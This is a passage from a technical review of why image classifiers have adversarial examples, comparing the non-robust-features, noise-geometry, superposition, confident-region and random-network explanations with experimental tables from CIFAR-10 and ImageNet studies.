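The definition is broader than the idea behind it, because it includes functions whose fragility has nothing to do with patterns in photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that every robust feature has a non-robust partner that agrees with it on all real data. For example, a function could give the right answer everywhere except at the points of an arbitrary, very fine grid, like the artificial error set described earlier. This function is useful because practically no photograph falls on the grid, and it is non-robust because every photograph has a grid point nearby.

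Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes some unintended cases, and they rely on experiments to exclude them. A network can learn something about photographs from a predictive pattern but not from another network's quirks.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they picked a target label and used PGD to find a change, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that made the network give that label. They then trained a new network from scratch on only the altered pictures, labelled with the targets instead of the true labels. The changes are practically invisible, so to a person the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

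One version of the experiment used a random target class for each image. The other used the next class in the list, so all the dogs were labelled "frog". Fixed targets make the test harder because everything a person can see in the picture is now consistently paired with a wrong label, and a network that learns from the visible dogs will call new dogs frogs.

The table shows how well the new networks labelled ordinary, unaltered test pictures. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet photographs of animals into nine broad groups.

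| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on fixed targets gave 43.7% of test pictures their true label, compared with about 10% for guessing, and 16.2% the shifted label. It had therefore learned more from the invisible changes than from the visible objects. When the changes came from an attack on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% of pictures given their true label and 65.5% the shifted one. Both training sets had the same shifted labels, so the changes themselves must explain the difference.

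These results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test pictures that other researchers had collected, where the networks trained on fixed and random targets scored 44% and 55%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the account to medical scans.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered pictures also contain traces of robust features. With random targets, ear shape starts out unrelated to the new labels. An attack that aims for "cat" may make the ears slightly more pointed, and a network could learn from that faint link. To measure this, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, trained a linear model on those features alone, and tested it on ordinary pictures. It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed ones.

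Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total seems to be for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. If we subtract 10 points for guessing from both 23.5% and 63.3%, robust features could account for at least a quarter of what the network learned from random targets. The share may be larger, because Goh looked only at linear features. With fixed targets, the robust features score below chance, so the network's 43.7% is better evidence for fragile features.

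Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from another network's mistakes without any adversarial changes to the pictures. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, had it label the training pictures, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled could read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

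Wallace concludes that the results of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that the features are precisely what passes between the networks. For example, a half-trained network might classify a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a new network can learn that association from the mislabelled horse.

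Distillation explains how the information gets from one network to the other, but not why it helps with new pictures. In one small example, Wallace trained a network to memorise random labels for 32 random points, then trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels, which guessing would match or beat only 1% of the time. Since the labels were random, no feature could have predicted them, so the second network must have copied what the first had memorised. But copying a memorised training set can't explain why, on CIFAR-10, the second network was right about test pictures that neither network had trained on.

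### Training on pictures stripped of fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the robust features and removing the rest. They treated the numbers in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the output as its features. For each training picture, they took another picture at random, altered it until its last-layer numbers nearly matched those of the first, and gave it the first picture's label. The features that the robust network uses should then still predict the label, but the rest should not, because they come from an unrelated picture.

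They trained an ordinary network on this "robustified" set. As a control, they made a second set the same way, using the features of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, with and without PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean pictures | ℓ2 changes up to 0.25 | ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
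| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures, instead of the usual ones, raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second kind of attack lowered that accuracy by at most 2 points. The usual fragility of ordinarily trained networks therefore comes partly from their training pictures.

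But a network trained on the robustified pictures is much less robust than the adversarially trained one, which suggests that the pictures still contain fragile features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the network trained on robustified pictures was right on 2.0% of test pictures and the adversarially trained one on 61.6%. They found that attacks on the first network mostly exploited fragile features, which had come back despite the filtering. They think fragile features are so tangled up with robust ones that no one can cleanly filter them out of a set of pictures. The experiment shows that changing the data can make a network rely less on fragile features, but it doesn't separate them from the robust ones.

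### Do fragile features help with other kinds of learning?

If fragile features are real patterns in pictures, we might expect other ways of learning to find them useful too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) with three self-supervised methods, which train on pictures without labels. One hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.

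Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust picture sets using the recipe from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on each set with the three self-supervised methods and with ordinary labelled training, then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. Each score is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a larger collection, Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.141 with a method that learns to remove noise from pictures.

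They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. However, low scores are also likely because a picture in the non-robust set still looks like the unrelated picture it started from, and a method that never sees labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern in it. The pattern can still predict the label, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful".

Their results on transfer are harder to set aside. Adversarial examples transferred easily between networks of three different designs trained on labelled data, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when those networks shared a design. So the fragile features a network learns depend heavily on how it was trained as well as on the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues had already said they did not mean to blame the dataset alone.

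### One boundary, two descriptions

An artificial task from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how the noise account and the features account can both be true of the same classifier. Each input is a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture, and its label is +1 or −1. Each number is drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of 0.072 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

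The sign of a single number matches the label only 52.9% of the time. But the average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or 0.018, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is therefore wrong on only about 3 inputs in 100,000.

The classifier's boundary is flat because it consists of all inputs whose average is zero. An input at the class mean, where every number is 0.072 times the label, lies 0.072 × √3072, or 4, from the boundary. If we add noise with σ = 2, the error rate is Φ(−4/2), or 2.3%. Under the noise account, we can recover the distance from that error rate, since −2 × Φ⁻¹(0.023) is 4. An adversary can flip the prediction by shifting every number just over 0.072 toward the opposite label, although the noise typically changes each number by about 28 times as much.

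On the features account, each of the 3,072 numbers is a weak but useful feature. An adversary who shifts each number by 0.144 changes its mean from 0.072 times the label to −0.072 times the label, so it now predicts the wrong label as well as it previously predicted the right one. Training produces a classifier that adds up these thousands of weak signals because together they are nearly always right, and the adversary's small shifts add up in the same way.

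Both accounts give the same distance to the boundary, but only the features account explains the boundary's orientation. It predicts that the boundary will be perpendicular to the line between the two class means, because the predictive signal lies along that line.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

This difference matters for transfer. Suppose two people each train a classifier on their own 1,000 inputs from the artificial task, by averaging the inputs of each class to estimate the direction between the class means. Chance differences between their inputs tilt both boundaries slightly. With a typical tilt, each boundary is about 3.66 from the class mean, and a step straight towards one boundary also moves the input towards the other by 84% of the step's length. A step of just over 3.66 fools the first classifier, and making it about a fifth longer, about 4.37, is enough for the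 attack to transfer to the second.

If the two boundaries were oriented in unrelated directions, the same attack would typically need to be about 55 times as long. The extra fifth also fits a 2013 experiment in which Szegedy and colleagues enlarged changes made for one digit classifier before trying them on another. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer because every accurate classifier for the task has to rely on the same weak features.

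Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed targets. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled ordinarily trained networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the altered pictures were also fooled more often by the attacks. We would expect this if some designs pick up the same fragile features as the original network more readily than others. With only five designs, other differences between them could have produced the same ordering, but no competing prediction follows from the noise account.

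### Fragile features as a cause of errors in noise

Fragile features could also cause the errors in noise, which the noise account leaves unexplained. The theoretical model of Ilyas and colleagues has two Gaussian classes that vary more in some directions than in others, and a simple case of it shows how this would work.

Suppose each animal has two measurements, shape and texture. Shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Texture barely differs between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that it predicts the class much better than shape does. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class mean divided by its variance, which gives texture more than 60 times the weight of shape.

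We can compare this classifier with one that uses only shape, and with the one that training on noisy measurements would produce.

| Classifier | Error on clean data | Distance from the average cat to the boundary | Error on the average cat with noise at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 2.3% | 1 | practically none |
| Most accurate on clean data | about 4 in 100 million | 0.12 | 12% |
| Trained with noise at σ = 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.46 | about 2 in a million |

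Relying on texture causes both the high error rate in noise and the short distance to the boundary. Noise at σ = 0.1 is small compared with the difference in shape, but as large as the average texture of a cat. Training on noise adds 0.01 to the variances of both features. This hardly changes the variance of shape but makes that of texture 26 times as large, so the classifier gives texture much less weight. The boundary is then almost four times as far away, and clean accuracy falls slightly. Ilyas and colleagues likewise expect training on noise to weaken a network's reliance on non-robust features more than its reliance on robust ones.

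There is evidence that real networks behave similarly. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) separated pictures into low frequencies, which are broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies, which are fine detail. When all but very fine detail was removed from ImageNet photographs, people could see almost nothing, but a network trained on what remained still labelled about half of the test photographs correctly. Natural pictures have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the noise swamps the fine detail first.

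They then perturbed CIFAR-10 images with one frequency at a time, keeping the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation at 4. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to the higher frequencies. If both methods work by reducing a network's reliance on fine detail, this explains why each improves resistance to both noise and attacks. Two of the study's researchers, Gilmer and Cubuk, had also worked on the noise paper.

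Frequency is only a rough guide to which features are fragile, though. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as artificial fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### What Gilmer and Hendrycks objected to

In a 2019 discussion of the features account in the journal *Distill*, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that networks' reliance on fragile features is a special case of their known reliance on superficial statistics, which hold in the training data but fail when conditions change. They thought researchers should expect a network that makes errors in noise to have adversarial examples, and should study all the ways networks are fragile instead of concentrating on tiny changes to the input.

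They warned that adversarial training can make a network worse in other conditions, citing a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% in fog. Yin and colleagues give those numbers for the most severe loss of contrast instead. The mix-up doesn't affect the argument, because Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation each significantly lowered accuracy in both severe fog and severe loss of contrast.

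Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the range of changes should be wider. They also replied that errors in noise can be a sign that a network relies on useful but non-robust features. On this account, better networks may keep making such errors, because the features improve accuracy. Researchers had mostly treated the errors as a defect that better networks would overcome.

This reply makes the two accounts compatible. Fragile features would explain why the network makes errors in noise, and the geometry of a nearly flat boundary would explain how close the nearest error is. By Gilmer and Hendrycks's broader principle, fragile features should also sometimes mislead a network without noise or an adversary. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports such cases in ordinary test pictures on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones.

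Which classifier is more robust can still depend on the account. The full version of the artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues has one extra number, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A classifier that uses only this number withstands any shift of less than 1 per number, so they call the number a robust feature. They prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on the task is right on at most 19% of inputs once an adversary can shift every number by 0.144. But the extra number is 1 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance, compared with 4 for the average of the others, so noise at σ = 2 reverses its sign 31% of the time. The "robust" feature is the worse one in noise here, so whether a feature is fragile depends on the threat model.

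### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that contain no usable feature. The method modifies PGD so that each step must push the network under attack towards the target label while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, keep giving the true label. This should remove any pattern the networks share.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. The table compares the new attack with ordinary PGD, for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5.

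| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the altered pictures: true labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Network trained on the altered pictures: shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new examples fool their own network almost every time but rarely transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns only what a person would see. Its accuracy of 2.8% is below chance because it has learned to label dogs as frogs. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, faults of one particular network.

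Nakkiran also built a task in which bugs are the only possible explanation. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight random variation in each pixel value, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier for this task resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. But when Nakkiran trained a neural network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel value flipped its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the training data produced a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

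Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, only that some do and would remain even if every bug were fixed. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks and that a new network can't learn from them. This strengthens the link between transfer and features, and weakens the idea that a new network can learn from any picture labelled by an old one.

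Nakkiran's experiment doesn't show how common bugs are among the errors an ordinary attack finds. Its ℓ2 changes were also five times as long as those of Ilyas and colleagues, so the bugs might be farther from the original inputs than the feature-based examples are.

Crawford and colleagues took up this question in 2026 and first confirmed the main results on both sides. With fixed targets, a network trained on ordinary PGD examples correctly labeled 33.4% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with only 7.8% for one trained on examples made with Nakkiran's method.

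To sort individual examples, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. They measured how much an adversarial change altered the copies' average output, then divided this by the typical difference in output between clean pictures of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the copies also classify the altered picture differently, so the change must have affected features that the networks share. A score near 0 means that only the attacked network misclassifies the picture, which suggests a bug. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

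| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At 8/255, a common limit in research, almost every attack on the ordinary network exploits shared features. At 1/255, most successful attacks seem to be bugs. The features account therefore explains the closest errors least well, and those errors determine the adversarial distance.

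Some of the low scores may be misleading. In the artificial task, a step of 3.7 fools the first classifier using only features that both classifiers share. If the second classifier's confidence matched its accuracy, it would still assign about 98% probability to the true label, and the example would count as a bug. A small change might therefore score low simply because it moves the input most of the way to the other networks' decision boundaries without crossing them.

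Sharpness-aware training provides better evidence that there are two kinds of error. This method looks for network weights that can vary slightly without much loss of accuracy on the training data. It cut the share of apparent bugs at 1/255 by more than half, but it left the average ℓ2 change needed to exploit shared features at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. If low scores came only from small steps along shared features, we would not expect a training method to remove so many low scores while leaving the features just as fragile.

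In principle, the noise account covers both kinds of error, because the error rate in noise includes every mistake, whatever its cause. But random noise may miss bugs because they are too fragile. Crawford and colleagues took examples made with Nakkiran's method and applied the small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes used in training. About 86% returned to their true label, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong one. If random noise also misses such errors, they resemble the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed, and the nearest error will be closer than the half-space formula predicts. In that case, sharpness-aware training should bring the measured distances closer to the formula's predictions.

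## Can the way networks represent inputs account for both kinds of error?

The features account attributes errors to the training pictures. Some recent proposals attribute them instead to how a network represents its inputs and divides them among classes. If one of these proposals also predicts errors in random noise, it could supply the cause that the noise account leaves out.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

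Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often assume that a network represents a property of its input, such as fur, as a direction in this space. In this section, "feature" means such a direction, whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined features as functions of the picture.

A layer with m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more features than that must let their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it then gets

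aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference. It usually stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. If all 100 directions have length 1, they must overlap by about 0.2 on average. Suppose 99 of the features each change by a small amount δ. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and shift the reading of the remaining feature by about 2δ, but an adversary who chooses the signs can shift it by about 20δ. The ratio is √99, the same kind of gap between random and chosen changes that a flat boundary produces.

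A network can ignore small interference by responding only when a reading passes a threshold. In a single layer, the inputs that just reach the threshold form a flat boundary, so the half-space formula applies. Interference that shortens an input's distance to this boundary must also make noise push the input across it more often.

### What the toy models establish

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks to compress inputs and rebuild them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten, because networks store more features per dimension when features are rare. They then let an attack change each input by 10% of the average input length. The more features per dimension a network stored, the more the attack damaged its output, except that the damage dipped where networks stored features in opposite pairs.

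Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so this experiment doesn't vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result. They also tried the reverse intervention, adversarial training, which reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. The resulting networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

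*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the correct label can be recomputed after any change to the input. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this information through a layer of m numbers. When m equaled the number of classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When m was five, accuracy under attack fell from 92% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty.

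Neither team reports error rates in random noise for its toy models, but we can calculate them for a small example. Suppose a network represents four classes with two numbers. It stores cat and truck as opposite directions on one axis, and dog and ship as opposite directions on a perpendicular axis. Its score for cat is the cat evidence minus the truck evidence, and its score for dog is the dog evidence minus the ship evidence.

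Suppose an input has evidence of 0.6 for cat, 0.5 for dog, and 0.1 each for truck and ship, so the correct label is cat. The network's cat score is cat minus truck, or 0.5, and its dog score is dog minus ship, or 0.4. An adversary can make the scores equal by lowering cat and ship by 0.025 each and raising dog and truck by 0.025 each, although the input still has more evidence for cat than for dog. The network's boundary is therefore a Euclidean distance of 0.05 from the original input. A network with four numbers, one for each class, could compare cat and dog directly, and its boundary would be 0.071 away, exactly where the correct label changes.

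At σ = 0.025, noise changes the first network's answer 2.3% of the time and the second's 0.2% of the time. The second network's changes are all correct, while at least 2% of the first network's answers are wrong. Superposition causes both the errors in noise and the adversarial examples here, and the half-space formula relates the two. Superposition explains where the boundary is, and the noise account explains why noise rarely reaches it, so the two accounts are compatible in this case.

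### Does superposition matter as much in image classifiers?

Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 changes of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in these networks directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders did this better on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

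Because this experiment began with adversarial training, it can show only that robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network. The features account could also explain the result, since a network that has learned to ignore fragile features has fewer features to store.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to changing superposition directly. They trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10 and inserted a layer of two to ten numbers just before the output. The table shows the average overlap between class directions, accuracy under PGD with pixel changes of up to 2/255, and accuracy under 15 common disturbances such as noise, blur and weather.

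| Numbers in the layer | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under common disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under common disturbances falls along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is low throughout. They conclude that the vulnerability to PGD is not a general effect of reduced capacity. But the results look less favourable to superposition when each score is divided by clean accuracy. The networks keep 85% to 87% of their clean accuracy under common disturbances. Under PGD, they keep about 20% with the narrowest layer and 15% to 17% with the others. A fivefold increase in overlap therefore made the networks no more fragile by either measure.

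Superposition in this last layer doesn't seem to be the main cause of either kind of error. Even when the layer had ten numbers for ten classes, PGD succeeded on about 85% of the pictures the network had labelled correctly. Superposition in earlier layers could still be important, and the adversarial distance could have changed without affecting accuracy measured at a single attack size.

The proposal does better at explaining what form attacks take. When Stevinson and colleagues made a network label a truck as a car, the attack also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with an average correlation of 0.89 in the layer of two numbers and 0.16 in the layer of ten. Some of the 0.89 correlation is unavoidable, because ten scores computed from two numbers can change in only two independent ways.

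Superposition may also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. In the toy task, separately trained networks arranged their features similarly when some classes often appeared together in the training data. When these correlations were strongest, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when there were none.

A better test would vary the layer's width and measure the noise error rate and adversarial distance on the same pictures. If superposition merely moves a nearly flat boundary, the two measurements should change together as the half-space formula predicts. If the distance shrinks while the noise error rate stays the same, superposition is creating errors that random noise misses, so test error in noise doesn't fully explain adversarial examples.

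### Class regions that pass close to every picture

Another proposal concerns the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. This report calls it the confident region. For most of their networks, it contains every picture that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) had already studied the dimension of such regions.

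To sample a region, Salvatore and colleagues start with a picture whose pixel values are all random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change it to raise the probability of the chosen class until it passes the threshold. After collecting many such pictures, they measure how widely the pictures spread using the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one. A second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, but for confident regions it gives only a lower bound.

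| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio of confident regions | Participation ratio of natural pictures in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, which matches pictures to captions | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, even a caption of random letters had a confident region with about as many dimensions as those of real captions.

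Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in so many directions must pass close to every picture, so an adversary can always reach it with a small change. They illustrate this with ellipsoids placed at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions. As an ellipsoid gains dimensions, its average squared distance from a random picture falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, whereas changes of 0.5 were enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every picture in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The ellipsoids therefore make it plausible that regions with more dimensions lie closer to pictures, but they don't explain why such small changes are enough.

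The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks. Networks that withstood more attacks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance the search covered from random starting pictures rose from near zero in the least robust networks to about 600 in the most robust. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for the "truck" region from natural pictures of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from random pictures. This matters because adversaries usually start from natural pictures.

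These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the sampling method makes the measured dimension depend on distance. If a region is close to every random starting picture, the search barely changes those pictures, and the samples stay almost as varied as random noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the 3,060 measured for the ordinary network could be the dimension of the starting noise, in which case the high dimension would be a result of short distances rather than their cause.

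The threshold is also a problem. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60 to 70%, even on test pictures they label correctly. Many real trucks therefore lie outside a robust network's confident region for trucks. Lower confidence alone could make these regions smaller and farther away.

A region's dimension is also a poor guide to the error rate in noise. A half-space and the grid of tiny balls described earlier both extend in almost every direction, so both would have a participation ratio near the maximum. Yet noise often lands in the half-space and almost never in the grid.

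The noise account can also explain the short distances in ordinary networks, without any measurement of dimension. Suppose a network confidently labels one in a thousand random pictures "truck". The isoperimetric bound holds for pictures with uniformly random pixel values if we replace σ with 0.4. At least half of all random pictures then lie within 1.23 of the region confidently labeled "truck", a squared distance of about 1.5.

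Salvatore and colleagues report no noise error rates, but the two explanations would be easy to compare. Researchers could count how many starting pictures are already in each region, then compare networks with similar counts but different participation ratios. If the distance still depended on the participation ratio, dimension would add something to the noise account. Training a network specifically to reduce the dimension of its regions would better test whether dimension affects the distance.

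### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has random weights, so it can't have learned any features, but its decision boundaries are still close to its inputs. Daniely (2025) proved this in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* for networks that assign one label when their single output is positive and another when it is negative.

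The simplest result covers a network whose first layer connects to all d input values, where d is even. The first layer's weights must be random in a way that favours no direction, and reversing the sign of an input must reverse the output. For any fixed input x and any number τ, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), either the output is exactly zero or some input within

τ‖x‖/√(d − 2)

of x gets the other label. Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. For 3,072 values, τ = 13 gives about a 99% chance that the label changes within 23.5% of the input's length.

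In the simplest network with random weights, which only adds up weighted pixel values, there is an even chance that the distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most 1.2% of the input's length.

The proof uses the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights. Because negating an input flips its label, each label covers half of the rotated copies of x. An isoperimetric theorem for rotations then shows that most copies are close to a copy with the other label. Since the weights favour no direction, x is as likely as any of its rotated copies to be near the boundary.

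Daniely proves similar results for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions. Here, d is the number of values at each position. An ordinary colour picture has three values per pixel, too few for the bound to be useful if the network reads it pixel by pixel. Another version covers ReLU networks, which replace negative values inside the network with zero, if their depth is fixed and every layer has enough values at each position.

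*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that in untrained networks too, the ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest boundary is, with high probability, at least about 1/√n of the input's ℓ2 norm, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of input values. This makes something like the grid of tiny balls very unlikely around any given input.

Random changes are much less effective than well-chosen ones in untrained networks too. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) studied untrained networks that classify strings of n zeros and ones. The nearest string with a different label is about √(n/ln n) bit flips away, but the number of random flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n.

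These results support the geometric part of the noise account. They also provide a guarantee that starts from a chosen clean input, which the noise account lacks for trained networks. The guarantee requires weights that are independent of the input, but training makes the weights depend on the pictures. The results also concern changes of label rather than errors, because an untrained network isn't expected to label inputs correctly.

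The results on untrained networks mean that learned features are not necessary for a decision boundary to be close to an input. But these results don't explain why attacks transfer between trained networks. Two untrained networks have independent random weights, so an attack on one should rarely work on the other. Learned features are still a good explanation for transfer between trained networks.

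We don't know how much of this geometry survives training. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* suggests that training should usually find a network with similar distances, because such networks are far more common than others. The paper also gives an exception, a network trained to output the last bit of its input. Flipping that one bit changes the network's answer, and the new answer is correct.

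One could test this by saving copies of several networks throughout training and measuring, at each stage, their error rates in noise, their adversarial distances and how often attacks transfer between them. If the short distances come mainly from the random starting weights, they should be present before accuracy improves. If fragile features take over as the cause, attacks should begin to transfer as the networks become accurate, and the boundaries should turn towards directions that the networks share.

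## Does the argument reach ℓ∞ and other kinds of change?

The half-space formula and the isoperimetric bound both measure distance with the ℓ2 norm. Many attacks and defences use the ℓ∞ norm instead, often limiting the change in each pixel value to 8 steps out of 255. Some attackers make changes that no norm describes well.

### From Euclidean length to the largest pixel change

Suppose that the boundary near a picture is flat, and that w is the direction at right angles to it, scaled to length 1. An adversary who may change every pixel value by up to t does best to change each one by exactly t, with the same sign as wᵢ. This moves the picture towards the boundary by t(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. If the boundary is at ℓ2 distance d, its ℓ∞ distance is therefore

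d / ‖w‖₁,

or d‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ if w has some other length. Franceschi and colleagues prove the same formula for linear classifiers.

For a flat boundary, the noise error rate determines d, but ‖w‖₁ can be anything from 1 to √n. The table shows the effect of this range for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, with noise at σ = 0.1.

| Pixel values the boundary depends on | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ∞ distance at 1% error in noise | Noise error rate if the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255 |
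|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.233 (59/255) | 38% |
| 55, equally | 7.4 | 0.031 (8/255) | 1% |
| All, in a random direction | about 44 | 0.0053 (1.3/255) | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| All, equally | 55.4 | 0.0042 (1.1/255) | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |

So two classifiers can have the same 1% error rate even though the nearest error is one step away for one and 59 steps away for the other. To predict whether an adversary with 8 steps will succeed, we need to know the boundary's orientation as well as the error rate.

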